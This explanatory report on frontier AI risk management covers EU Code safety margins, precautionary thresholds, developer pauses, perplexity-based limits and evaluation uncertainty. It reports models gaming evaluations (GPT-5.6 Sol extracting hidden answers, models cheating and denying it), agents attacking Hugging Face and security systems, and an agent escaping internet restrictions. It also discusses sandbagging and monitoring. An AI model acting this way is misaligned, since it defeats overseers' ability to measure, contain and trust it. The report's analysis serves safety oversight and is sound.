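The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, uses elements of all three forms. The Code is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Its Safety and Security chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, covers only the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed it would apply to five to fifteen companies. The chapter deals with *systemic risks*, roughly those of large-scale harm to health, security, rights or society.

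Under Measure 4.1, a company that signs the Code must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk it has identified, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must define the tiers by the model's capabilities, though it may add other measures, such as estimates of risk. If tiers do not suit a risk, the company may use other criteria, unless the Code itself specifies that risk. The company must also explain how it uses the tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk, and justify why this keeps those risks acceptable.

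When the company applies its criteria, it must include a safety margin that is "appropriate" to the risk and takes account of limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas:

- the sources of the risk, such as improvements in the model's abilities after the assessment;
- the assessment, such as incomplete elicitation or the past accuracy of similar assessments;
- the safeguards, which people may get round, switch off or subvert.

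Measure 4.2 allows the company to develop, sell or use the model only if the risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or the company can foresee that they soon will be, it must bring them to an acceptable level before proceeding. Depending on the case, that means withholding, restricting or recalling the model, adding safeguards, and assessing the risk again. The company must also send the EU's AI Office a report that gives its reasons for proceeding, the details of its safety margins, and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold.

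The company must define a tier that the model has not reached, so there is always a limit ahead. It must also estimate when it will pass the highest tier that any of its models has reached, and may give this estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution.

A company could sort the components of the safety margin in Measure 4.1 into reducible and irreducible uncertainty, since they resemble the entries that the invented company sorted in its register. The measure does not name these categories, so this is an interpretation of the Code, but it would help a company see which parts of its margin further testing could shrink.

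The Code does not set an acceptable level of risk or the size of the safety margin. Two companies with identical test results could therefore reach opposite decisions and both comply, if each justified its reasoning. The Code also uses marginal risk in one place, where it exempts a company from protecting a model against theft if anyone can already download a more capable one. This works fairly well because a thief would gain little.

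### Margins that grow with uncertainty

METR's template shows how a company could apply the Code's general requirement in practice. In an early version, based on a draft of the Code, METR proposed numerical margins wherever a company can calibrate its tests well. The company would express the margin as a percentage or proportion, base it on the accuracy of past evaluations, and widen it for more severe risks. Where numerical margins are not feasible, it would rely on expert judgement, set cautious milestones and put more effort into elicitation.

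Under the August 2025 version, a company that cannot find qualified outside evaluators despite an early search must treat its assessment as more uncertain and widen its safety margin. METR also wants the margin to reflect known weaknesses in the safeguards. For example, a user may rephrase a harmful request so that it looks innocent, or split it into harmless parts and send them to different models.

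METR leaves the numbers to the company, but invented ones show how such a margin could work. Take the template's threshold of eight hours for hacking. Suppose that users of the company's past models eventually managed tasks 1.5 times as long as its testers had. The company also expects new tools to lengthen the tasks a model can manage by 25 per cent before the next assessment. It should then act when a model's measured score reaches

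8 ÷ (1.5 × 1.25) ≈ 4.3 hours

A model that scores 4 hours passes. If the company has found no outside evaluators and raises the first factor from 1.5 to 2, the trigger falls to 3.2 hours and the same model fails. Evaluators would not have made the model safer, but they might have justified the narrower margin and saved the company the cost of extra safeguards. Paying for them is therefore a buy-down, though it would not reduce the allowance for tools that nobody has built yet.

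The weak point is the record of past errors. A company that has released three models has only three observations for estimating the first factor, and the fourth model may differ from all of them. If a model deliberately performs badly in tests, the testers' earlier errors are a poor guide to how much they have missed. In a version revised in November 2025, METR stated that it did not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels, or that the template represents what METR would recommend if regulation did not require such a document.

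### When a developer cannot rule it out

Under a precautionary rule, a company that cannot rule out that its model is over a threshold treats it as over the threshold and applies the stronger safeguards. The Code supports this approach in general terms, since its signatories recognise the importance of the precautionary principle where scientific data are too poor or too few for a complete assessment.

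According to METR's August template, Anthropic took a precautionary approach with Claude Opus 4 (released in May 2025), as did OpenAI with ChatGPT agent (released in July) and Google with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Each company determined that its model *may* have reached its threshold for biological risk and put the corresponding safeguards in place. In February 2026, OpenAI extended this precautionary approach to cybersecurity when it treated its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in that category.

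METR used the three biological cases to define a threshold in its template. Any model with similar scores on biology tests is presumed to be over the threshold until better evidence shows otherwise. That evidence might come from a study in a real laboratory measuring how much the model helps people carry out the work. The company may proceed under safeguards while it pays for the study, and relax them if the results are reassuring.

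If the company assumes that the model is above the threshold and is mistaken, it pays for safeguards it did not need, and some honest users lose answers they wanted. Biologists studying a disease, for example, may ask many of the same questions as someone trying to spread it. The Code's signatories recognise this problem and aim for safeguards that do not unduly reduce a model's usefulness in medicine. If the company instead assumes that the model is below the threshold and is mistaken, people outside the company may be hurt before anyone discovers the error.

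A simple calculation shows when precaution is worth its price. Let *p* be the probability that the model is over the threshold, *L* the expected loss if it is over and unprotected, *r* the share of that loss that the safeguards would prevent, and *C* their cost, including the loss to honest users. The company should apply the safeguards when

p × r × L > C

Suppose the safeguards cost £20 million and would prevent 80 per cent of the £2 billion loss expected if the model is above the threshold. They are worth applying if *p*, the probability that the model is above the threshold, exceeds 20 ÷ 1,600, or 1.25 per cent. A company that is 95 per cent sure its model is below the threshold should therefore still apply them, because using them unnecessarily wastes only £20 million, while omitting them when they are needed leads to an expected £1.6 billion of preventable harm.

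The answer depends heavily on *L*, which nobody can estimate well for a disaster that has never happened. The company also bears most of *C*, while the public bears most of *L*, so its managers have a financial reason to decide that the doubt is resolved. For the same reason, a rule that uses the phrase "cannot rule out" needs to state a confidence level. No test brings *p* to zero, so without a stated level the rule either covers every model or leaves the decision to the managers' discretion. In the example, ruling out the danger would require more than 98.75 per cent confidence.

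Once precautionary safeguards are in place, it is also less urgent to find out whether the model's ability was over the threshold. But the company will need to understand that ability better before its next model approaches a higher threshold, so the uncertainty should stay on the register as reducible, with a date for the study that would settle it.

### Uncertainty in the companies' frameworks

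Stelling and colleagues, most of them from the research organisation SaferAI, compared the published frameworks of twelve developers with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They used 65 weighted criteria in four areas of equal weight, and scored each criterion from 0 per cent (not mentioned) to 100 per cent (exemplary). Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher first scored three of the areas and a second scored the fourth, and two others checked all the scores.

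| | Overall | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Median of twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

The last row describes a hypothetical company that adopts the best practice in the group for each criterion. It would score only 39 per cent for analysis and evaluation, the area that includes acceptance limits. Every real company scored below 25 per cent on defining the risk it would tolerate. None scored above 10 per cent on setting measurable targets for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get round them.

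The scores rate the companies' published frameworks, not their safety. A company may do more or less than it publicly promises, and a badly chosen threshold can score as well as a good one. The criteria come from an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote this paper, and SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The ranking also depends on what the assessors count. Meta came just ahead of Google DeepMind here, but far behind it in another assessment that considered more than frameworks. The finding that no company publishes a probability it would accept is more reliable because it requires much less judgement.

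The passages on risk tolerances and thresholds that Stelling and colleagues quote do not mention reducible or irreducible uncertainty. The three largest developers deal with uncertainty in other ways, and linking these to the distinction is a matter of interpretation.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) relies mainly on elicitation to reduce uncertainty, and Stelling and colleagues scored its account of elicitation methods at 90 per cent. It gives less guidance on how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. In a critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch judged the text clearly better than its predecessor but complained that the sections on safeguards generally omit the level of assurance required.

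Anthropic's May 2025 policy was the only one to schedule repeated tests by both elapsed time and increases in computing power, which limits how outdated a measurement can become. For one level of dangerous ability, it required safeguards that make attackers "highly unlikely" to consistently obtain seriously dangerous help, but it attached no number to that phrase and set no equivalent standard for the next level. Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3 in February 2026 and changed its commitment to pause at the same time, so its score of 34 per cent does not apply to its current rules.

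Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* summarises the company's risk acceptance criteria but applies none of them to misalignment, because the company regards its thresholds for that danger as exploratory. The company does acknowledge that arguments for the safety of a misaligned model depend on assumptions, such as how the model tends to behave. Stelling and colleagues found no other company that makes this explicit. Leaving out a limit is an honest response to deep uncertainty about where to put it, but it leaves a company with no defined point at which to stop. Google DeepMind could have set a provisional limit with a wide margin.

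### The case for flexible thresholds

Developers have reasons for avoiding fixed numbers. The science is young, and a precise threshold is misleading if the test behind it is poor. Cohere, a Canadian developer, leaves self-replicating AI out of its framework because, it says, studies of the danger lack mature methods and clear theories of how harm would occur. A company that commits to one test may also have to keep using it after researchers have found a better one. If a cautious company stops at its limit while a careless rival continues, the public may be no safer.

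The law may also encourage vagueness. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, so a company can reduce its risk of fines by promising less. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be practical while so much is technically uncertain, but they object that most companies keep it even for major decisions such as pausing development, and do not make clear who has the final say. Outsiders then cannot predict what a company will do or check whether it kept its word.

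A company could set a clear limit on the harm it will tolerate and name the person who decides, while still letting its testers replace a test when a better one appears. The Code allows a signatory to revise its framework if it records what changed and why. The company could add its own rule that no change to a limit takes effect between a test result and the decision that depends on it.

OpenAI's current revision of its Preparedness Framework illustrates both sides of the argument. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on 18 August the company announced it was rewriting the document, most of which dates from 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. (OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company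 that hosts AI models, in July.) Thresholds from 2023 may well be poor guides to 2026 models, but a company whose models are about to cross a limit is also the one most tempted to move it. OpenAI announced stronger monitoring and earlier safeguards at the same time, so the new limits may turn out stricter. It does not appear to have published them by early October 2026.

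## Planning training runs and schedules

Once the invented company has a register and an acceptance limit, it can turn them into a plan that gives every buy-down task and every margin an owner and a date. *Gates* separate the stages, and the programme may pass each gate only when it has the stated evidence.

| Date | Step | Owner | If the evidence is missing or bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January | Gate: start training, with stronger protection against theft under construction | Head of security | Training waits |
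| 1 March | Gate: continue training, if the half-trained model's abilities are within the expected range | Head of testing | Pause the run and test further |
| 1 May | Gate: open the model to staff, with the protection and monitoring in operation | Head of security | Staff wait |
| May to July | Buy-down: three stages of tests | Head of testing | Draw on the margin |
| 31 July | Gate: release | Chief executive | Move the date or restrict access |
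| August | Margin: time for slow tests or repairs | Finance director | Announce a later date |

Putting the tasks on a calendar shows a mistake in the register, which had the ability tests and the paid attacks both finishing in June. The same staff supervise both, so the tests must cover the model's abilities first, then its conduct, then its safeguards. If they start on 1 May and take four weeks each, they end on 24 July, a week before the release gate.

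### How much time to hold

Tests rarely take exactly as long as planned. Suppose each stage averages 4 weeks with a standard deviation of 1 week, and the stages vary independently. The averages add up to 12 weeks. The standard deviations do not simply add, because a quick stage often makes up for a slow one. Their squares add, so the standard deviation of the total is √(1² + 1² + 1²), or about 1.73 weeks. If the total follows a bell curve, there is an 80 per cent chance that it will be no more than 0.84 standard deviations above the average:

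12 + 0.84 × 1.73 ≈ 13.5 weeks

The company can be 72 per cent confident of finishing by 31 July and 80 per cent confident of finishing by 3 August. Sharing one margin across the three stages makes the schedule shorter than giving each stage its own 80 per cent margin, which would take 14.5 weeks. But if one cause, such as a shortage of engineers, slows all three stages equally, the standard deviation of the total time is 3 weeks, and the schedule with a shared margin must also be 14.5 weeks long.

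Now add a 30 per cent chance that the last stage shows the safeguards to be inadequate and the company has to rebuild them, which takes 6 weeks. The finishing time now follows one of two bell curves, centred on 12 and 18 weeks. The date *t* that the company will meet with 80 per cent probability satisfies

0.7 × Φ((t − 12) / 1.73) + 0.3 × Φ((t − 18) / 1.73) = 0.8

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its average. The answer is about 17.3 weeks, or 30 August. The chance of finishing by 31 July falls to 50 per cent.

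Adding 1.8 weeks (30 per cent of 6 weeks) to the earlier date gives 15.3 weeks, which the company would miss about 30 per cent of the time, because the rebuild takes either six weeks or none. The date also depends heavily on the estimated chance of a rebuild. At 10 per cent it would be 14.1 weeks, and at 40 per cent 18 weeks. With so few past releases, the company has little basis for choosing between those figures.

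### What an early prototype is worth

If the safeguards work, a 17.3-week schedule reserves nearly four weeks more than the company needs. If they don't, the 80 per cent date is about 19.5 weeks, so the schedule is about two weeks too short.

The company could find out sooner by fitting the planned safeguards to an older model in February, while the new model is still training, and paying attackers to try to break them. If the safeguards fail, engineers can rebuild them in March and April, and the tests can still start on 1 May. If this prototype correctly shows whether the design works, the 80 per cent date returns to 13.5 weeks. Even if the prototype catches only four in five bad designs, the chance of a late rebuild falls to 6 per cent and the 80 per cent date is about 13.8 weeks.

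If each week of delay costs £1 million, a late rebuild costs £6 million in delay, and a 30 per cent chance of one costs £1.8 million on average. A reliable prototype is worth up to that amount. Adding 3.8 weeks of margin makes the company less likely to break a promise to customers, but it doesn't make the rebuild less likely or shorter. The prototype has to come early, because the same trial in June would only give the company earlier notice that it would be late.

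The older model must also resemble the new one closely enough for the result to carry over. Developers face this difficulty whenever they use a small training run to learn about a larger one.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI took that approach in August 2026, a few weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking in its framework.

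Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described two interruptions to *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The company had paused this training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research systems and staged attacks on them. It was also holding back its largest planned run while it trained and tested at a smaller scale to see how the models behaved, check the safeguards and gather more evidence of *alignment*, meaning that a model acts as its developers intend and accepts human oversight.

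The hold can be read as a gate and the smaller runs as a buy-down, though OpenAI did not use those terms. The company also added protection against whatever the smaller runs might miss. It had previously concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, but now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations involving tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

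OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, and disclosed the restart four days later in *Path to Astra* (2026). It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

By then OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. It had also tested models in a scenario based on the Hugging Face attack, giving them very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. This is encouraging, but OpenAI did not state how many tests it ran, so the result does not show how low Astra's true rate is.

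These results concern Astra, whereas the large run was for future versions of it. *Path to Astra* does not include results from the smaller runs or state what evidence the company required before restarting. OpenAI wrote that it set the higher standards while it was holding the runs back, so at least some of the criteria came after the decision to stop. Outsiders know when the company restarted but cannot check whether the evidence met a standard set beforehand.

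Within a month of the restart, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models because an agent had found a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. The newsletter writer thezvi describes the episode in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The episode shows that the August work had left a gap in containment, but not that restarting the large run was a mistake.

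### Safety cases for training

On 29 September OpenAI published guidelines on how a developer could build a safety case for reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes three parts: alignment training, containment and monitoring. One guideline is to track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and to set "blocking thresholds" for that rate. A threshold that stops a run from continuing is a gate in the sense used here.

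Another guideline addresses the weakness of small prototypes by having developers test *checkpoints*, saved copies of the partly trained model. Developers would first analyse whether the test was safe, and if it was, they would have the checkpoints attack the company's own containment systems. A checkpoint resembles the finished model more closely than any smaller model does. The model may still gain abilities after the last checkpoint, so the developer needs several checkpoints and some margin after each.

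The Indian Express quotes OpenAI as calling safety cases an "aspirational north star", so in September they were not yet a firm condition for continuing a run. OpenAI acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because unexpected behaviour emerges at each new level of ability. thezvi doubted that the proposals would be enough but judged them far better than existing practice if OpenAI carried them out in full.

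By 18 November OpenAI had gone further, introducing safety cases and requiring a safety review before a model moved from research to staff use, or from staff use to public release, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company accepted that this would slow its releases, and judged that, for now, developers should train their most advanced models without live internet access. Its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, so it is unclear which ones the group must see.

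### Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause

Anthropic's written policy used to commit the company to pausing the training of powerful models if their abilities exceeded its ability to control them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026), in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

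According to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, April 2026), the new version relies on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the risks. A roadmap item resembles a buy-down task, though this is again an interpretation. The item becomes part of a gate only if training has to wait when the work is late.

The company gave competition as its reason, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on. The strength of this argument depends on whether rivals would carry on and how much a lead is worth.

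Critics can reply that the condition for pausing will almost never hold. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If every company adopted the same rule, only the leader could ever have to pause, and only when it was well ahead. The newsletter Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, makes a similar objection to a June 2026 pledge under which Anthropic would slow down only if every rival did, arguing that the company will never have to keep it.

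Anthropic has delayed work since dropping the commitment. When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic maintained that its own guardrails prevented misbehaviour that might call for one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed *pretraining*, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. He wanted time to improve alignment and protect the model from theft, and said no particular incident had prompted the decision. ANI's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* adds that the company had begun waiting 14 days before using a significantly more capable model to help improve its successors. Amodei wants the law to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

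The delay counts against the suspicion that a company will never stop without a formal commitment. It is harder to judge whether the delay works as a gate. Amodei said that Anthropic would extend it if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January, but Anthropic decides what progress is satisfactory. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors. Tech Trenches takes this as evidence that the company did delay something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

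### How competition uses up a margin

A company could hold schedule margin purely for its own convenience, and its size would then depend on what a week costs. Let *W* be the cost of each week that the company waits after its work is finished, and *L* the cost of each week that it overruns its announced date. The cheapest date to announce is the one it will meet with probability

L / (L + W)

If a week's overrun costs four times as much as a week's wait, that probability is 80 per cent, and with a 30 per cent chance of a rebuild the date is 17.3 weeks. If a rival then comes close to releasing a similar model and the cost of waiting doubles, the probability falls to 67 per cent, which brings the date forward to 14.7 weeks. The chance that the safeguards will need rebuilding is still 30 per cent, but the schedule has lost most of the time held for the rebuild.

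The pressure may grow as the work proceeds. Suppose the first two stages finish on time, at the end of week 8. The company has not used any of its margin, so managers may conclude that it can announce week 14 instead. The chance of meeting that date is only about 68 per cent, because the tests so far have provided no evidence about whether the safeguards need rebuilding. An 80 per cent chance still requires about 17.6 weeks.

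GAO lists this kind of pressure among the causes of bad estimates, since managers sometimes deliberately shorten a schedule to make a programme more attractive to its backers. AI developers describe this pressure too. In July 2026, leaders at several of them signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter stating that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone (summarised in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue.

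A late release need not endanger the public if the company keeps its gates closed until the evidence arrives. The danger is that managers will treat the date as fixed and shorten the last stage of testing to meet it. The invented company can guard against this by linking each part of the schedule margin to an entry in the register and releasing that part only when evidence settles the entry. The time held for a rebuild would stay in the plan until the safeguards had passed. The finance director controls the margin because the chief executive, who answers for the release, has the strongest reason to use it. Giving an outside evaluator a record of the original dates and evidence requirements would answer part of the objection to Anthropic's delay.

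None of this changes the cost of waiting while a rival continues. To lower that cost, the rival has to wait too.

### A common limit

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed an arrangement of this kind on 22 November 2026. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* he argued that developers should compare their models by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen in training. A model processes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the developer records the probability *p* that the model gave to the one that actually came next. The average over *N* tokens is the log-perplexity:

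log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

A lower score means better prediction. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69 with natural logarithms. On OpenAI's main test set, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Models scoring below 0.8 have shown striking new abilities in mathematics and hacking. Pachocki stressed that nobody could have known beforehand that these abilities would appear at those scores.

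He expects more surprises between 0.68 and 0.7. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI does not know what the new abilities will be and may not be testing for them. In the register's terms, the score is measurable but the abilities that come with it are deeply uncertain.

Pachocki therefore proposed common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. One such milestone is a successor to today's *chain-of-thought monitors*, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. He warned that AI could bring major advances in training methods as soon as 2027, too quickly for safety research to keep up. Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence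 metric* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the plan.

Such a limit can stop a run before anyone has identified a particular danger. Under *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier scheme for joint pauses, a developer instead pauses when its model fails a set of evaluations. Other developers learn of the dangerous ability and pause related work, and all resume only after meeting safety thresholds. This gives developers a specific problem to fix, but the scheme can respond only to dangers that the evaluations detect.

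Perplexity has a serious limitation of its own because it measures only pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored almost the same, though they were nearly three years apart. Almost all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training and from models that reason at length before answering. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed that progress, so the "other measurements" would have to capture much of it.

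Perplexity scores are also difficult to compare across companies because developers divide text into tokens differently and use different test sets. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief does not consider the scores directly comparable. Pachocki set no initial limit or date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that his proposal also does not specify how to measure the milestone or who would verify it.

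About a week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, returned to the idea and suggested that the test for crossing the first limit should be how well developers can monitor their models. They did not say how anyone would enforce this or what role governments would play. The Greek trade publication InfoCom reports in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) that OpenAI said its own pause hurt it competitively, and that it had to make the choice without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

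A common limit would reduce that cost only if each company could check that the others had stopped. OpenAI's perplexity figures come from its own internal code, and InfoCom reports that outsiders cannot verify them. In one version of *Coordinated Pausing*, a single auditor evaluates several developers' models. With access to each company's models and training records, such an auditor could also check a perplexity limit, but the companies would first have to agree on a shared test set and on the limit itself.

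## Reducing uncertainty through testing

The invented company has scheduled twelve weeks of tests before its release gate, and each result could be wrong for several reasons. Suppose the testers report that the new model completes 30 per cent of a set of hacking tasks. They may have run the tasks too few times, so that luck affected the figure. Their elicitation may have been incomplete, meaning that a better prompt or more computing time might have brought out more ability. The tasks may not resemble what a real hacker does. The model may also have recognised that it was being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, and changed its behaviour.

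Repeating the test reduces only the error due to chance. If the team runs the same tasks ten thousand times with the same prompts, it gets a very precise figure that still contains the other errors.

| Source of error | Do more runs reduce it? | What else reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Yes | Nothing as cheap |
| Incomplete elicitation | No, if the set-up stays the same | Better tools and prompts, a larger computing budget, specialist testers |
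| A test that measures the wrong thing | No | Different tasks, stricter marking, studies in realistic settings |
| Evaluation awareness | No | More realistic tests, comparison with records of real use |

### What a clean record shows

When testers look for a rare failure, such as a model complying with a dangerous request, they may not see it at all. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95 per cent bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

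p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

An upper limit of 1 per cent on the failure rate requires about 300 trials without a failure, and a limit of one in a million requires about 3 million. At £1 a trial, the first result costs £300 and the second £3 million.

One failure in 300 trials raises the bound from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent, and the team would need 473 trials with no more than one failure to bring it back down. Even with a bound of 1 per cent, the model could comply with as many as 10,000 of a million dangerous requests.

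The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the testers wrote 30 versions of a request and sent each one ten times. If the model always responds to a given version in the same way, they have in effect run only 30 trials, and the bound is nearly 10 per cent. They would have learned more by sending 300 different versions once each. Even then, the bound would apply only to requests like the ones they wrote, and an attacker will look for other kinds.

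### Ten attempts at a network attack

Testers can run far fewer trials of a long task than of a short one. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network, "The Last Ones", in which an attacker needs 32 steps to get from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that the attack would take human experts about 20 hours. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that one version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10.

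The later version appears to be twice as good, but ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 per cent for the earlier version and from about 26 to 88 per cent for the later one, so the intervals overlap widely. If the versions were equally able and had nine successes between them, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 37 per cent of the time. AISI would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30 and 60 per cent.

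AISI reports that the later version also completed a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates. A developer that tests an early version and releases a later one therefore has to repeat at least some of the tests.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, the same score as the earlier Mythos version. But ten attempts per model are weak evidence for either calling the two models equal or ranking them.

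### How much ability a test brings out

AISI found that models complete more steps on its network when testers let them use more tokens, up to the 100 million tokens it measured. A model that fails with a low token limit may therefore succeed with a higher one. In that case, repeating the test at the low limit would only make testers more confident in the wrong conclusion that the model can't do the task. Ziosi and colleagues note that the abilities of advanced models also depend on the prompt, the tools connected to the model and the systems it works with.

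A company can look for signs of incomplete elicitation by plotting a model's score against the token budget. Suppose a model completes 16 steps on average with 1 million tokens, 20 with 10 million and 24 with 100 million. The score is still rising at the largest budget, and on this trend another four steps would require a billion tokens. The company should either test with as large a budget as a serious attacker could use or allow a safety margin for the difference. If the score had stopped rising, a larger budget would probably add little, but better tools or prompts might still raise the score.

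Refusals can also hide ability, since a model that refuses to attack a practice network may well be able to do it. In its guidance on outside evaluations, OpenAI wants testers to explain how they checked for refusals that obscure the behaviour they meant to measure. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI provided a "railfree" version alongside the finished one.

When a model completes the hardest test available, testers know only that its ability is at least what the test requires. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that this happened with Zero Energy, a newer simulated network that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both completed the test, the latter in just over five hours, and AISI said it "was solved the first time we used it".

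In December 2026 AISI described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because the models had carried out original security research, which AISI had not seen models do before. However, the simulated network had no human defenders, and the models ran without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks. AISI's result is a lower bound on the models' ability, but the models might succeed less often against a company with security staff watching.

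### A score that depends on the marking

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much uncertainty can remain after an expensive evaluation. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. On one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and on others it submitted unfinished work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and the estimate depends on how METR scores those attempts:

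| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, and no number of further runs on the same tasks would show which scoring rule to use. More runs might improve the middle estimate somewhat, because METR discarded the runs in which the model cheated, which left no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. More runs would still add no data for a task if the model cheated every time.

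The right scoring rule depends on what the developer wants to know. If it wants to know whether the model can do a week of programming without cheating, a stolen answer is no evidence that it can and not good evidence that it cannot, because the model did not do the work. If the developer is worried that the model might get round restrictions on its own behaviour, the cheating is an important result. The developer should choose the rule before it sees the scores, for the same reason it sets its acceptance limit in advance.

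Constantin (July 2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that AISI had tested five of the most advanced models for cheating on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. Testers therefore have to read the records of what a model did and repair the tasks that let it cheat.

Even if a model does not cheat, a test may measure too narrow a skill. AISI also uses short hacking puzzles, and Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of the expert-level ones. But each puzzle tests a skill in isolation, so a high score does not show that a model can link together the dozens of steps across several computers that a real attack requires. AISI built "The Last Ones" to test this ability.

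METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a reasonable way to use incomplete evidence, but some of that evidence came from the developer, which also had the right to approve METR's post before publication. METR states that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, and warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

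### A trial in a real laboratory

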